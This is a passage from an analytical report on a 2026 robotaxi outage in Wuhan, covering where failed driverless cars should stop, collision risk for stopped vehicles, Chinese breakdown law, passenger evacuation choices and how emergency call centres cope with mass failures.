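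They propose that remote operation should only be possible where the car can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, using a dedicated system. They also quote BSI guidance that stopping in a straight line is "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre ...". Some of the cars in Wuhan may have been under remote control when they stopped, but it is unlikely that a hundred were.

Under the heartbeat design, if the backend failed for every car at once, all the timers would start together, and cars with the same time limit would stop within seconds of each other, wherever they were. A faulty software update would more likely stop cars one by one, as each installed it or restarted. Passengers' estimates of the time are too rough to show which pattern fits. The cars' records could show this, because each should contain the time of the last message received and the time braking began.

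### Two minutes to an exit or two hours in a lane

The risk of a stopping place depends partly on how long the car stays there. Kröger and Brettin cite Gyllenhammar and colleagues, who judge a minimal risk condition by how often cars carry out the manoeuvre, how risky the position is, and how quickly someone resolves the situation.

A robotaxi that loses its backend while travelling at 60 kilometres per hour, 2 kilometres before the next exit, needs two minutes to reach that exit. If it brakes in its lane instead, it may stand there for up to two hours, as some passengers in Wuhan reported.

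Let *d* be the risk per minute of driving on and *s* the risk per minute of standing in the lane. Driving on has the lower total risk if

2 × *d* < 120 × *s*, or *d* < 60 × *s*.

Driving on could be up to 60 times as dangerous per minute and still be the better choice. If the car slowed to 30 kilometres per hour, the trip would take four minutes and the limit would fall to 30.

This is only an illustration, and nobody has measured *d* or *s* for Apollo Go's cars. It also holds the risk constant, although the risk is probably highest in the first minutes after a stop, before a queue forms and slows the traffic behind. The car also still has to find somewhere to stop after the exit.

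The result depends heavily on the waiting time. If help arrived after ten minutes, driving on would lose its advantage once it was only five times as dangerous per minute. A designer who expects cars to fail one at a time, with a remote driver or field crew free to help, might therefore reasonably choose an in-lane stop for some faults. In a common-cause failure, the same rule leaves a hundred cars waiting for the same help, and the waits become much longer.

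A car cannot easily detect how many others have failed, especially if it has lost its connection. So the designer has to plan for the long wait, at least for faults likely to affect many cars at once, such as losing the backend.

### When driving on would be worse

The example above assumes that the car can still drive properly. With several kinds of fault it cannot:

- **Perception.** A car that can no longer detect other vehicles should stop as soon as it can do so under control.
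- **Brakes.** A car with failing brakes should use what braking it has left while it still works.
- **Steering.** A lane change could end with the car across two lanes.
- **Power.** A reserve that is only large enough for a stop may run out before the exit.
- **The driving software itself.** If the fault may have corrupted the ADS, or if someone may have hacked it, then its own report that it is healthy is not worth much.

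*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* likewise describes the choice of fallback as dependent on the fault. Research on brake, steering and other hardware failures concentrates on keeping enough control for an emergency manoeuvre. The review also reports that existing designs rarely connect these fallbacks to regulators' definitions of a minimal risk condition. A car may therefore have a well-tested way of stopping even though no one has shown that it stops in an acceptable place.

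*Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018), which describes early planning software for Baidu's open-source platform, calls for "an immediate emergency behavior" and a warning to humans once the modules that supply the planner stop working normally. This makes sense if the planner no longer has data about the road, but it would be a poor response to losing the backend, since the car can still detect its surroundings. The paper does not show how Apollo Go's taxis handled either fault in 2026.

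Moving too soon is also risky. In a 2023 San Francisco case collected by Tandon and colleagues, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who ended up under a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. It should have stayed where it was, and a rule that always prefers the roadside would have led to the same mistake.

Moving a car that has already stopped brings further risks. Kröger and Brettin mention that the remote operator could lose the connection partway, that the fault could make the car swerve into the left lane, and that other drivers may not expect a stationary car to move. They relied on their own analysis and two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, so these risks are expert judgements, not measurements. They are still good reasons for a car to leave the lane before it stops, if it can.

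### The Tesla robotaxi in Dallas

A case in Texas shows that an attempt to pull over can itself be frightening. Chris Ramos was one of the first passengers after Tesla launched robotaxi rides without an on-board supervisor in Dallas in April 2026. According to the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* (2026), the car missed an exit, ended up on a highway and sped up to match traffic moving at 80 to 90 miles per hour (about 130 to 145 kilometres per hour). Then it suddenly began to slow down.

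The screen showed a message that the vehicle was finding a safe location to pull over. A Tesla support agent came on the line, but the connection dropped seconds later. Ramos felt unsafe, though the article reports no collision. The trip of about 11 miles took 54 minutes.

Stopping in the lane at those speeds would have been far more dangerous. The better alternative was to drive on to the next exit, since the car had just kept up with the traffic and the report mentions no failed sensor or brake.

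The article does not explain why the software tried to stop the car. Tesla's service area in Dallas covered only about 30 square miles, so the highway may have been outside it, but that is a guess. If so, the car was probably following the general rule that an ADS should stop when it leaves its permitted conditions. In such cases, Kröger and Brettin allow a remote operator to accept some risk and have the car continue slowly to an exit instead.

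A later incident database entry, the OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi Malfunctions on Dallas Highway, Raising Safety Concerns*, says in its AI-generated summary that the attempt to pull over required human intervention. The summary may have merged two events, because the Miami Herald describes a support agent taking over at another point, when the car was circling a hotel far from Ramos's destination. Electrek reports that in August the same passenger filmed a Tesla robotaxi stuck in the middle of a road, so Tesla's cars evidently had trouble with both kinds of stop.

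### Whether stopping in the lane was correct in Wuhan

Industry sources told The Paper that the stops in Wuhan were a deliberate safety strategy and that such situations were "not uncommon" in the industry's development, in EVMagz's translation. But Zhu Xichan told Wang that the cars should ideally have been able to pull over.

Both can be right, because the sources were explaining why the cars stopped and Zhu was criticising where.

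Witness accounts fit a deliberate stop fairly well. TechNode reported flashing hazard lights, and passengers described working screens and doors, so at least some of the cars still had power. The ADS may not have been in control, though, since a separate emergency function could also brake the car and switch on its lights.

Apollo Go cars had also stopped abruptly before the outage. On one of Smith's rides in early 2025, the car halted suddenly near an off-ramp, and a recorded voice said the emergency brake had engaged.

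On another ride on a congested freeway, the voice warned Smith, for no apparent reason, not to leave the car. The similar warnings Zhou remembered from before her car stopped may therefore have been ordinary messages too. If so, they are no evidence of when the fault began.

The industry sources and China Daily both compare the stops to those of Waymo's cars in San Francisco, which China Daily says had a built-in condition that required them to stop in place. But a car waiting at a dark traffic light on a city street is in much less danger than one stopped on an elevated ring road. Kröger and Brettin explain that city traffic is slower and that city drivers are more used to stopped vehicles.

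In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets, which suggests that the industry had some warning before the Wuhan outage. Tandon and colleagues conclude that failed cars should pull over to a safe area before they stop.

Some of the cars that stopped in a traffic lane may have had no shoulder to reach, and heavy traffic may have prevented others from changing lanes. That could justify stopping in the outer lane, but it is a weaker justification for stopping in a fast lane, because those cars had a better lane to aim for. If the cars tended to drive on the left, as Smith observed, a rule to brake wherever they were would often have left them in the worst lane.

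A minimal risk condition can include a stop within the car's path, so the definition does not determine where a failed car should stop. Smith, who calls the concept "rather hopelessly confused", notes that the model example has always been a stop on the shoulder or otherwise outside an active lane. He also says that a system should arguably count as Level 3 if it leaves the car in an unreasonably dangerous position while it waits for remote help. By that test, the cars on the Third Ring Road would have trouble qualifying as Level 4, whatever the reason for their stop.

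Lu's car might provide better evidence. If it later left the main carriageway, as Wang reports, there was a better place to stop within reach. If it also drove itself there, without first recovering from a fault, it could have gone there in the first place. That would be strong evidence against the design, though from only one car. If a remote driver moved it, the move would show only that the steering and brakes worked and that the connection had returned by then.

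If most of the cars had lost only their backend, as Zhu suspects, they could still perceive the road and steer, and he is probably right that they should have left the lane. If they had also lost perception or planning, stopping where they were may have been the best option.

For stretches without a shoulder, Kröger and Brettin suggest a stricter rule, under which an ADS should not drive where a minimal risk manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable place, even if it is able to drive there. In Wuhan, this rule could have closed parts of the ring roads to Apollo Go, unless its cars could continue to an exit without their backend. It could also have closed some of the bridges, which many trips across the city have to use.

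## Protecting passengers in a car stopped in traffic

Passengers whose taxi had stopped in a middle lane could stay inside, where another vehicle might hit it from behind, or get out and cross moving traffic on foot. An Associated Press story in The Republic (2026) reports that some got out on their own, while others were too afraid to because vehicles were passing on both sides. Which choice is safer depends on how fast the traffic is, how early drivers can see the car, how long help will take and whether there is anywhere safe to walk to.

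### How hard the impact could be

A driver who sees a stopped car ahead covers some distance at full speed while reacting, and more while braking. For a speed *v*, a reaction time *t* and a deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

*D* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*).

A driver travelling at 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second), the limit on the Wuhan freeways that Smith described, needs about 69 metres to stop if they react in 1.5 seconds and then brake at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The car travels 33.3 metres before it starts to slow down and another 35.3 metres while braking.

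If the driver first sees the stopped car at a shorter distance *x*, the impact speed *u* follows from

*u*² = *v*² − 2 × *a* × (*x* − *v* × *t*).

At 50 metres, only 16.7 metres remain for braking, and the impact is at about 58 km/h.

A heavy truck cannot brake as hard as a car. At an assumed deceleration of 5 m/s², it needs about 83 metres to stop, and it would hit the stopped car at about 65 km/h if its driver first saw it at 50 metres. Air brakes also take a moment to build up pressure. Another half a second of delay, which the table leaves out, raises the stopping distance to 94 metres and the impact speed to 75 km/h, so the truck would barely have slowed down.

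| Distance at which the driver first sees the stopped car | Impact speed of a car | Impact speed of a truck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 m | 72 km/h | 74 km/h |
| 50 m | 58 km/h | 65 km/h |
| 60 m | 40 km/h | 54 km/h |
| 70 m | Stops in time | 41 km/h |
| 80 m | Stops in time | 19 km/h |
| 90 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The truck's weight affects the passengers more than its extra speed does. If the two vehicles move off together after the impact, a car as heavy as the taxi arriving at 58 km/h suddenly pushes the taxi to 29 km/h. A 20-tonne truck arriving at 65 km/h pushes a 2-tonne taxi to about 59 km/h. These figures are simplified, since vehicles in real crashes crumple, spin and hit barriers, but the passengers' fear of the trucks was reasonable.

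All these figures assume an alert driver on a dry road. Road engineers use more cautious figures. Taiwan's rules on road signs, in the copy published by Taipei City Government, list a safe stopping sight distance of 135 metres for a design speed of 80 km/h, about twice the result above.

An inattentive driver can hit a vehicle ahead even with a clear view of it. In February 2026 a ride-hailing driver on Chongqing's inner ring road ran into a three-wheeled motorcycle in the same lane and killed its rider. Jiulongpo District Government's *九龙坡二郎重庆市内环快速路“2·2”一般道路交通事故调查报告* (2026) puts the car's speed at 75 km/h on a straight, dry and lit road with good visibility. The driver was tired and had not noticed the motorcycle. The comparison with Wuhan is imperfect because the motorcycle was moving and its rear light did not work, while the Apollo Go cars were stopped and witnesses cited by TechNode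 saw their hazard lights flashing.

### When the vehicle in front swerves

On a busy road, drivers often cannot see far past the vehicle in front. Suppose a driver follows 30 metres behind a 5-metre-long van. The van's driver notices the stopped taxi late, changes lanes, and clears the lane 15 metres before the taxi. The driver behind first sees the taxi from 50 metres away (30 + 5 + 15) and hits it at 58 km/h.

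That driver may have been keeping a normal distance. Article 43 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Road Traffic Safety* (2015) requires a gap long enough for emergency braking. A gap of about 33 metres is enough if the van brakes, because both vehicles need the same distance to brake and the gap only has to cover the distance travelled while the driver behind reacts. But if the van swerves, that driver needs the full 69 metres to stop.

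Each approaching vehicle poses the same risk until a queue forms and slows the traffic. Another vehicle very probably hit at least one of the hundred or so cars that stopped in Wuhan. That would be a risk of about 1% per car for the evening, or several per cent if the reports of multiple crashes are right. This average includes cars on quiet streets, so the risk in the middle of a ring road was probably higher.

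### What a human driver would do

When an ordinary taxi breaks down, Article 52 of the same law requires its driver to turn on the hazard lights immediately and move the car where it does not impede traffic. If the car is hard to move, the driver must keep the lights on, set up a warning sign and, when necessary, report to the police.

Article 68 has stricter rules for expressways. The warning sign must stand more than 150 metres behind the car, and the occupants must quickly move to the right shoulder or the emergency lane and call the police. The current Chinese text of the law, amended in 2021, places the sign in the direction from which traffic is coming, although the English translation wrongly places it ahead of the car.

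The distance of 150 metres is sensible because, at 120 km/h, the highest limit on Chinese expressways, the formula above gives a stopping distance of 129 metres for a car. Huanqiu, the website of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, says people can measure 150 metres on the road by counting ten dashes in a lane line with their gaps, since each dash is 6 metres long and each gap is 9 metres.

Other authorities ask for less:

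- **Taiwan:** Taipei City Government (2022) gives 5 to 30 metres on roads with speeds up to 40 km/h, and 30 to 100 metres on faster roads. In congested traffic, the driver may hang the sign on the back of the vehicle.
- **Indiana:** On divided highways after dark, Indiana Code's *Divided highways during time when lights are required; warning devices; requirements* (2017) requires warning devices about 100 and 200 feet (30 and 61 metres) behind the vehicle, in the centre of its lane.
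- **Colorado:** Colorado Transit's *Section 4 Breakdowns*, a policy for drivers of passenger vehicles, tells them to get out of traffic if they can. If they have to stop for more than ten minutes on a divided highway, they should put out triangles at 10, 100 and 200 feet. It also asks for a triangle beyond any hill or curve that hides the vehicle from other drivers within 500 feet.

By the Colorado policy, every passenger who waited more than ten minutes on a Wuhan ring road should have had triangles behind the car.

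An Apollo Go taxi can switch on its hazard lights, but it has no driver to put a warning triangle on the road, walk a frightened passenger to the barrier, or wave at other drivers with a torch.

Hazard lights alone are a weaker warning than a triangle because drivers can't see them until the car itself is in view. Huanqiu describes a crash in Jiangsu province in which a car hit the central barrier of an expressway and stopped between two lanes. The driver had no triangle and turned on the hazard lights, but two cars failed to avoid it. Police held the driver of the last car fully responsible for the pile-up because that driver had followed too closely. They still fined the first driver 100 yuan and gave that driver three penalty points for not putting out a warning sign.

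Giving this job to passengers would be a bad idea. Walking 150 metres back takes about two minutes, and on an elevated road without a shoulder they would be walking towards traffic in or beside a live lane. An operator could fit a lit sign to the back of the car, similar to the one Taiwan allows in congestion. The sign would make the car easier to recognise as broken down, but it would not warn a driver whose view is blocked by a van.

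An operator could also send the car's last known position to navigation apps and electronic road signs to warn drivers long before they can see the car. This could work even after the car lost its connection, if the operator's servers still had its position.

### A gap in the law for driverless cars

The duty to move people off the road applies to expressways (*gaosu gonglu* in Chinese law), and Wuhan's ring roads may not legally be expressways. The investigators in Chongqing call that city's ring road a *kuaisulu*, an urban fast road. If Wuhan's ring roads are also *kuaisulu*, only Article 52 applied to the stopped taxis. That article neither requires occupants to leave the car nor specifies how far away the warning sign must be.

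A proposed revision of China's road safety law would close part of this gap. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) reports that lawmakers received the draft for its first reading in August. The public could comment on it until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026).

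Article 65 in Newly Possible's *Draft Revision*, an unofficial English translation, would require occupants to move to a safe location if the car is hard to move, whatever type of road it is on. On expressways, Article 83 would make the driver responsible for moving the passengers quickly to the right shoulder, the emergency lane or another safe place. The current law puts this duty on the occupants.

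This would be an improvement for passengers in ordinary taxis, but a driverless taxi has nobody to do it. The draft's chapter on automated vehicles would make the manufacturer or importer deal with traffic violations committed while the automated driving function is active. It does not specify who should place the sign or lead passengers to safety. It would also require manufacturers to supply emergency manuals and training for a vehicle's owners and managers, but not for its passengers.

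Newly Possible's *Page-Aligned Guide to Automated-Driving Provisions* notes that the ordinary breakdown rules may apply alongside the special chapter, and do apply when automation is off. So if the ADS switches off once the car has stopped, the law might treat the taxi as an ordinary car whose driver must look after the passengers, even though it has no driver. The simplest fix would be to assign these duties explicitly to the operator.

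### Whether to get out

Chinese traffic police teach drivers who break down on an expressway to pull over, get everyone out and only then call the police. In one Huanqiu report, an officer tells a driver who had stopped in an emergency lane that it was wrong to make calls in the car, and that people should be behind the guardrail before phoning.

A crash near Wenzhou in eastern China supports this rule. Huanqiu reports that expressway police saw on camera a car stopped in the fast lane with its hazard lights on. The driver was sitting inside, phoning a car dealership. Police told everyone to go behind the guardrail. One minute after they left the car, a Mercedes hit it and spun it through a full circle. The driver of the stopped car had put the warning triangle only 20 metres back, a distance that a car at 100 km/h covers in 0.7 seconds, and the Mercedes driver was distracted.

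These people had to get out of a fast lane, as some of the Wuhan passengers would have had to. But it was mid-morning, police could see the traffic, and there was ground behind the guardrail. Police also have a reason to publicise cases where leaving the car saved lives, so news reports probably include more of these than cases where people died while crossing.

People can still be hit after leaving the carriageway. In July 2025 a truck driver on an expressway in Guangdong lost control and hit people standing outside the guardrail, killing one and injuring two, according to Meizhou Municipal Government's *梅州五华济广高速公路“7·1”一般道路交通事故调查报告*. The investigators found that the driver was not paying attention.

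Passengers on an elevated road cannot follow the advice to go behind the barrier, because the other side is a drop to the street below. If the road also has no shoulder, a passenger who reaches the edge still stands beside moving traffic, without a car body or seat belt for protection. The nearest ramp may be a long walk away.

Crossing also takes longer than it may seem. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second needs about 3 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide, and a vehicle at 80 km/h covers 65 metres in that time. Crossing two lanes takes almost 6 seconds, during which the vehicle covers 130 metres. Someone walking at 0.8 metres per second needs a gap of nearly 200 metres to cross the same two lanes. Such gaps may be rare on a busy ring road, and the speed of approaching headlights is hard to judge at night.

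The choice depends heavily on the wait. Let *s* be the risk per minute of sitting in the stopped car, *r* the risk per minute of standing at the roadside, and *c* the one-off risk of crossing. For a wait of *T* minutes, leaving is safer if

*c* + *r* × *T* < *s* × *T*, or *T* > *c* / (*s* − *r*).

Nobody has measured these risks for a Wuhan ring road, but suppose, for example, that crossing is as dangerous as 20 minutes in the car, and that a minute at the roadside is a fifth as dangerous as a minute in the car. Passengers should then leave if they expect to wait more than 25 minutes. If the roadside is no safer than the car (*r* ≥ *s*), they should stay however long the wait is.

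The risks also change during the wait. Once a queue forms behind the taxi and traffic slows to walking pace, crossing becomes much safer, though people still have to watch for motorcycles between the lanes. So it can make sense to stay in the car at first and leave later, even if the car's condition hasn't changed.

Passengers on the elevated roads who stayed in their seats therefore made a defensible choice, at least for the first few minutes. It is harder to say whether staying was still defensible for those who waited well over an hour. They could not have known at the start that help would take so long.

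### Doors that open and doors that are safe to open

Reuters and the passengers' accounts suggest that the car doors in Wuhan were unlocked but opened onto passing trucks. A stopped car should tell its passengers whether the doors are locked or traffic makes it unsafe to get out, because someone who wrongly believes the door is locked may panic or try to break a window.

Traffic in China keeps to the right, so the right-hand door is usually the better exit. That side is safe if the car has stopped next to a pavement or a wide shoulder. In a middle lane, the doors on both sides open onto traffic. In the far left lane, the left door may open towards the central barrier, but the space beside it can be too narrow to stand in.

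The car could give a loud warning at the first pull of a door handle and open the door at the second. If the side and rear sensors still worked, it could also warn of an approaching vehicle. Opening at the second pull would be better than locking the doors on any side with moving traffic, which would stop a child from jumping out but could be fatal in a fire. A robotaxi run by Pony.ai, another Chinese company, caught fire on a Beijing road in May 2025, without injuring anyone, according to Reuters.

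Under Article 69 of the draft law, drivers would have to remind passengers to take care when opening the doors of a car parked temporarily on the road. In a driverless taxi, a recorded voice would have to give the reminder.

Doors also need to work without electricity. The unnamed passenger who walked away from a stopped taxi in Wuhan opened the door with a button. A door button usually sends an electrical signal to the latch, so it may do nothing if the car has lost power. A mechanical release, such as a handle connected to the latch by a cable, still works. Passengers may need it most after a collision that has cut the power. The release should be easy to find in the dark, and its label should be readable without the screen.

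### The blocked door in Guiyang

Passengers can be trapped behind a working door if something blocks it. In June 2026, a driverless minibus carrying passengers and a people carrier collided in Guiyang, a city in southwestern China. The minibus had a door on only one side, and the people carrier stopped against it, so the passengers could not get out, the Chinese technology site 快科技 reports in *无人驾驶载客车上路被撞出事故 乘客被堵门下不来* (2026).

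The minibus was a RoboBus, a Level 4 vehicle made by the local company PIX Moving. It has no driver's cab and has room for 6 to 15 seats, and the company runs it at 20 to 40 km/h. The minibus and the people carrier both appeared to have been moving slowly. The people carrier had scrapes along the driver's side, but neither vehicle had structural damage.

快科技 based its report on a video that internet users posted, and it was still waiting for an official explanation of the cause. The report does not mention how long the passengers waited, whether the minibus had an emergency window or whether anyone was hurt.

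Even so, the case exposes a weakness in the design, because a minor collision blocked the only door without bending any metal around it. A door on each side would have helped, as would a window or roof hatch that passengers could open. A human driver could not have opened the blocked door either, but could have asked the other driver to move, if the people carrier still worked.

After a rise in arson attacks on city buses, the *机动车运行安全技术条件* drafting note (2016) said that the requirements for fire safety and easy escape in China's basic vehicle safety standard fell short of what the public and officials expected. It proposed stronger protection for buses. A robotaxi is much smaller and normally has doors on both sides, but a barrier on one side and a crashed vehicle on the other could also trap its passengers.

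### Safety cards, pull handles and hammers

By June 2026, Apollo Go cars that had returned to service in other cities had new safety cards inside, according to 王. The cards show where the emergency pull handles and escape hammers are and how to use them.

王's column is self-published, but it includes photographs, and a card inside a taxi is easy to check, so this part is fairly credible. 王 also describes the changes as an upgrade of the safety equipment inside and outside the cars. The evidence for that is weaker, because although the cards were new, the handles and hammers may already have been there on 31 March, with nothing to draw passengers' attention to them.

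If the handle opens the door mechanically, it will work when the car has no power. The hammer is for when the doors are blocked or jammed, or the car is sinking. It can break ordinary tempered side windows, but laminated glass holds together when it cracks, so a card should show passengers which window to break.

Neither tool would have helped the passengers on the Third Ring Road much, because they could already open their doors. They needed to know whether to get out, and 王 does not mention any advice on the card about when to stay and when to leave.

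### What the screen should say

One Wuhan passenger saw an on-screen message that began "Driving system malfunction", in the translation in The Independent's *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The message advised staying in the car with the seatbelt on and promised that staff would arrive within five minutes. The advice was good for such a short wait on a fast road.

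The wait turned out to be longer, though, and an agent then told the passenger they could leave. The agent may have had a good reason, such as the street being quiet, but a passenger should not have to choose between two instructions from the same company.

A better first message would tell passengers that the car has stopped in a traffic lane, that they should keep their seat belts on, and that the doors are unlocked but open onto traffic. It should tell them to leave at once if they see smoke or fire. It should also show the road, direction and nearest exit, since a passenger who has not been driving may not know where to send the police. The screen should show an arrival time only if a staff member has accepted the job.

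The car has to store these messages itself, because it may have lost its connection to the backend. It could also change them without help from staff when its own sensors detect that the situation has changed:

- The traffic behind has stopped in every lane that the passengers would have to cross.
- Another vehicle has hit the car.
- The battery is overheating or there is smoke in the cabin.
- The promised time has passed and nobody has come.

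In the last case, the screen should show that help is late and that passengers should call the police on 122. The instruction should not simply change from "stay" to "leave", because the traffic may be as dangerous as before.

A car whose sensors have failed cannot assess the traffic. It should display a message saying so, rather than an instruction that appears to come from someone who can see the road.

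### Passengers who cannot follow the instructions

The car should give the same message in both speech and text, and in more than one language, because blind passengers and small children cannot read a screen and visitors may not know Chinese. Deaf passengers need the text and a way to write to staff, because the emergency button starts a voice call. Raised markings would help blind passengers find the pull handle.

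Some people understand the advice but cannot act on it alone. A wheelchair user may be unable to get out without a ramp, and an adult with two small children cannot easily carry both across a lane. The Road Traffic Safety Law requires a guardian or another responsible person to lead preschool children on the road, as well as people whose mental illness or intellectual disability prevents them from recognising or controlling their actions. It also requires blind people to use a cane or another guide, and vehicles to give way to them. Passengers stopped in the middle of a ring road at night cannot rely on these protections.

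Passengers who need help getting out should by default stay belted in the car unless there is a fire or a similar danger. Because this leaves them exposed to traffic for longer than passengers who can walk away, police and field crews should reach them first. The operator could let people note in the app that they need help getting out, but it should also ask by phone, because the person who ordered the ride may not be in the car.

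### A procedure for staying or leaving

The steps below combine the Chinese rules with the reasoning above. They are a proposal, not official advice, and instructions from police at the scene take priority.

1. **Check for fire, smoke or rising water.** If there is any, leave immediately by the safer door. Use the emergency handle if the button does not work, and break a side window if the doors are blocked.
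2. **Otherwise, keep the seat belt on.** Sit upright with your head against the headrest, because the most likely impact is from behind.
3. **Look at both sides before touching a door.** If one side opens directly onto a pavement, an emergency lane or a wide shoulder, get out on that side. Go behind the barrier if there is solid ground there, and stand well away from the car so that a crash cannot push it into you.
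4. **If you would have to cross a live lane, stay in the car for now.** Call 122 from your seat and give the road, direction, lane and number of passengers. Mention anyone who cannot walk or needs to be carried.
5. **Do not walk back along the road to put out a warning triangle.** Ask the police to warn the traffic.
6. **Check again every few minutes.** Leave if the traffic has stopped in every lane you need to cross, or if police have blocked those lanes, and if there is a safe place on the other side. Keep children and anyone who needs support within reach, and look for motorcycles between the queues.
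7. **If help is late but the traffic is still fast, call again before you reconsider.** A long wait is a reason to leave only if you can see both a large enough gap and a safer place to stand.
8. **Once you are out, stay out.** Do not go back for luggage, even if the car appears to have started again.

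## Answering calls for help when many cars stop at once

A passenger in a stopped robotaxi can call the police immediately, but most passengers who described the Wuhan outage tried Apollo Go first. They pressed the SOS button, called from the rear screen, opened the app or dialled the hotline, and many waited a long time for an answer. Having four ways to reach the company gives passengers little protection if all four depend on the same servers or the same few staff.

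### What each route depends on

Baidu has not published how its cars connect calls for help. The table shows what such routes generally need.

| Route | What it needs | What could block it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SOS button | Power and a modem in the car, a mobile network, the operator's phone system, a free agent | A fault in the car, a failed server, too many callers |
| Call from the rear screen | The same, plus a working screen | The same, or frozen screen software |
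| App | The passenger's phone, mobile data, the operator's app servers | Failed servers, or an order that the backend has closed |
| Telephone hotline | The passenger's phone, the public telephone network, a free line and agent | Too many callers |
| Police (122) | The passenger's phone, the public telephone network, a free police operator | A general network failure, too many callers |

If the SOS button starts an ordinary phone call, the call can go through even when the car's driving data cannot. If the car instead sends the call over the internet through the backend, the button fails when the backend does. The rear screen may well use the same connection, in which case it is not a real backup for the button.

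The app's display comes from the operator's records, which can be wrong. Lu's app still showed an active trip while his car was stopped on the Third Ring Road, but another passenger's order was cancelled while the car was stuck on an overpass. A cancellation could be dangerous if staff use the list of active orders to find occupied cars, because they might think the car is empty. Nobody has reported that this happened.

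The hotline does not need any equipment in the car, but the agent normally needs the backend to find the car. During a backend failure, a passenger may therefore reach an agent who cannot see where the car is or send it an instruction.

Of a passenger's options, calling the police on 122 depends least on Baidu, although the police may still need the company's help to move the car. A 26-year-old livestreamer who gave his name as Luka told Bloomberg, in an article that Insurance Journal ran, that he needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, which asked him to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, and they arranged for someone to drive the car to a safe place.

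Luka and Lu are probably the same person, since the name, the nearly two-hour wait and the order of events all match. If so, a human driver moved Lu's car off the ring road, so the move doesn't show that the car could have pulled over by itself.

### Why the same button worked for one passenger and not another

One passenger's SOS call connected after a little over ten seconds, but 凤凰网 reports that the system cut off every call one man made. WIRED's *Robotaxi Outage in China Leaves Passengers Stranded on Highways* describes a video that a woman posted on Rednote, in which she pressed the SOS button and got a message that it was unavailable. She could not get through by phone either, and said she had to force the door open to get out.

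Baidu has not explained any of this, so the following explanations are inferences:

- **Too many callers.** A call centre can limit the number of people waiting and disconnect the rest. Someone who pressed the button early would get a quick answer, and later callers would hear the call start and then drop.
- **An unstable connection.** A student surnamed He told WIRED that her car stopped four or five times before it stopped for good. If its connection kept failing and returning, an SOS button in such a car might work one minute and fail the next.
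- **A fault before the call began.** The "unavailable" message suggests that the car's software rejected the request, perhaps because it could not reach the server that sets up calls.
- **Different equipment.** The cars may have had different modems or software versions.

Too many people calling at once is the most likely main cause, because passengers also struggled to get through on the hotline, which doesn't use the car's equipment. That doesn't easily explain the "unavailable" message, unless the software also shows it when the queue is full. Baidu's call records could settle the question by showing whether calls reached the company's phone system. Calls that never reached it failed in the car or the network, and calls that dropped after reaching it would suggest a problem at the call centre.

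### The promise of staff in five minutes

The student was travelling with two friends when their car stopped in front of an intersection on a quiet road. The screen showed a message asking them to stay in their seats and wait for a company representative to come "in five minutes". It took about 30 minutes to reach an agent by phone. The agents kept saying they would report the problem to a superior, but would not say how long the wait would be. Nobody came, and after another hour the three got out and went home.

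The passenger whose SOS call connected quickly had seen the same promise. The two cars were in different situations but displayed the same figure, and it was wrong both times, so it was probably fixed text written for single breakdowns.

Reaching even a single stopped car within five minutes would have been ambitious. A crew driving at 30 kilometres per hour covers 2.5 kilometres in that time, so it could serve an area of about 20 square kilometres. Baidu would have needed about 150 crews, spread evenly over its 3,000 square kilometres, to reach any car that quickly.

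When the operator cannot know the wait, the screen should not give an arrival time. It can still give the passenger useful facts:

> We received your request at 8:47 pm. Many cars have stopped, and we do not yet know when staff can reach you. We will update this message at 9:00 pm.

The car should display this only after the operator's server has confirmed that the request arrived. Without confirmation, it should display a message that the request has not reached staff and that the passenger should call 122 from their own phone. If no update comes by the promised time, the car can switch to that message automatically.

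Once staff have dealt with some of the cars, the operator can give a range based on actual waits, such as 40 to 70 minutes. A company might reasonably worry that such a long estimate would make people walk into traffic, so the message should include advice on when to stay and when to leave. A false five-minute promise only delays the problem, and passengers who find out it was false have less reason to trust the advice that came with it.

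### What a hotline worker can see

An Apollo Go representative told City News Service that they knew of no widespread malfunction. The representative may have had orders not to comment, but could also have been telling the truth.

Call-centre software typically opens a separate record for each caller, with that person's order and car. Ten agents with one caller each therefore see ten separate faults. Each agent might ask the dispatch team for a field crew and honestly tell the passenger that a specialist is on the way, unaware that a hundred other requests are waiting. This would explain why everyone who answered one passenger's calls claimed to have sent somebody.

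An operator normally has another team that watches the whole fleet on a map. But if the backend has failed, the map may be blank or show old positions, so passengers' calls may be the earliest reliable sign that many cars have stopped.

Software could detect that many cars have stopped by counting the calls for help. If the call centre usually gets 20 calls in a busy hour, or one every three minutes, ten calls within two minutes would almost never happen by chance. The software could then warn every agent on screen that many cars have stopped, and show a list of known locations and an agreed text to read to callers.

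### A queue of 100 callers

If 100 passengers call at the same moment and each call takes 6 minutes, 10 agents will answer them in ten rounds. The last callers wait through nine rounds, or 54 minutes. With 50 agents, there are two rounds, and the longest wait is 6 minutes.

For *n* callers, *c* agents and *m* minutes per call, the longest wait is

*W* = (*n* / *c* − 1) × *m*,

with *n* / *c* rounded up to a whole number.

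| Callers | Agents | Minutes per call | Average wait | Longest wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 27 min | 54 min |
| 100 | 50 | 6 | 3 min | 6 min |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 9 min | 18 min |
| 50 | 10 | 6 | 12 min | 24 min |

Baidu's staffing that night is not public. Two passengers reported waits of about 30 minutes, which is close to the average in the first row, but many other combinations of callers, agents and call lengths would give the same wait.

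The example is also simplified, mostly in ways that make it optimistic. Drivers stuck behind the cars, passengers' relatives, and people whose booked taxis have not arrived may also call. A passenger may press the SOS button while a friend in the next seat calls the hotline, which puts one car in the queue twice.

People also call back when nobody comes. Ten agents can take 100 calls an hour. If each of the 100 passengers calls every half hour to ask where the staff are, 200 calls arrive every hour, and the queue keeps growing until people give up or get out of their cars. Passengers will probably call again if an agent makes them a false promise.

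### Why staffing for average demand fails

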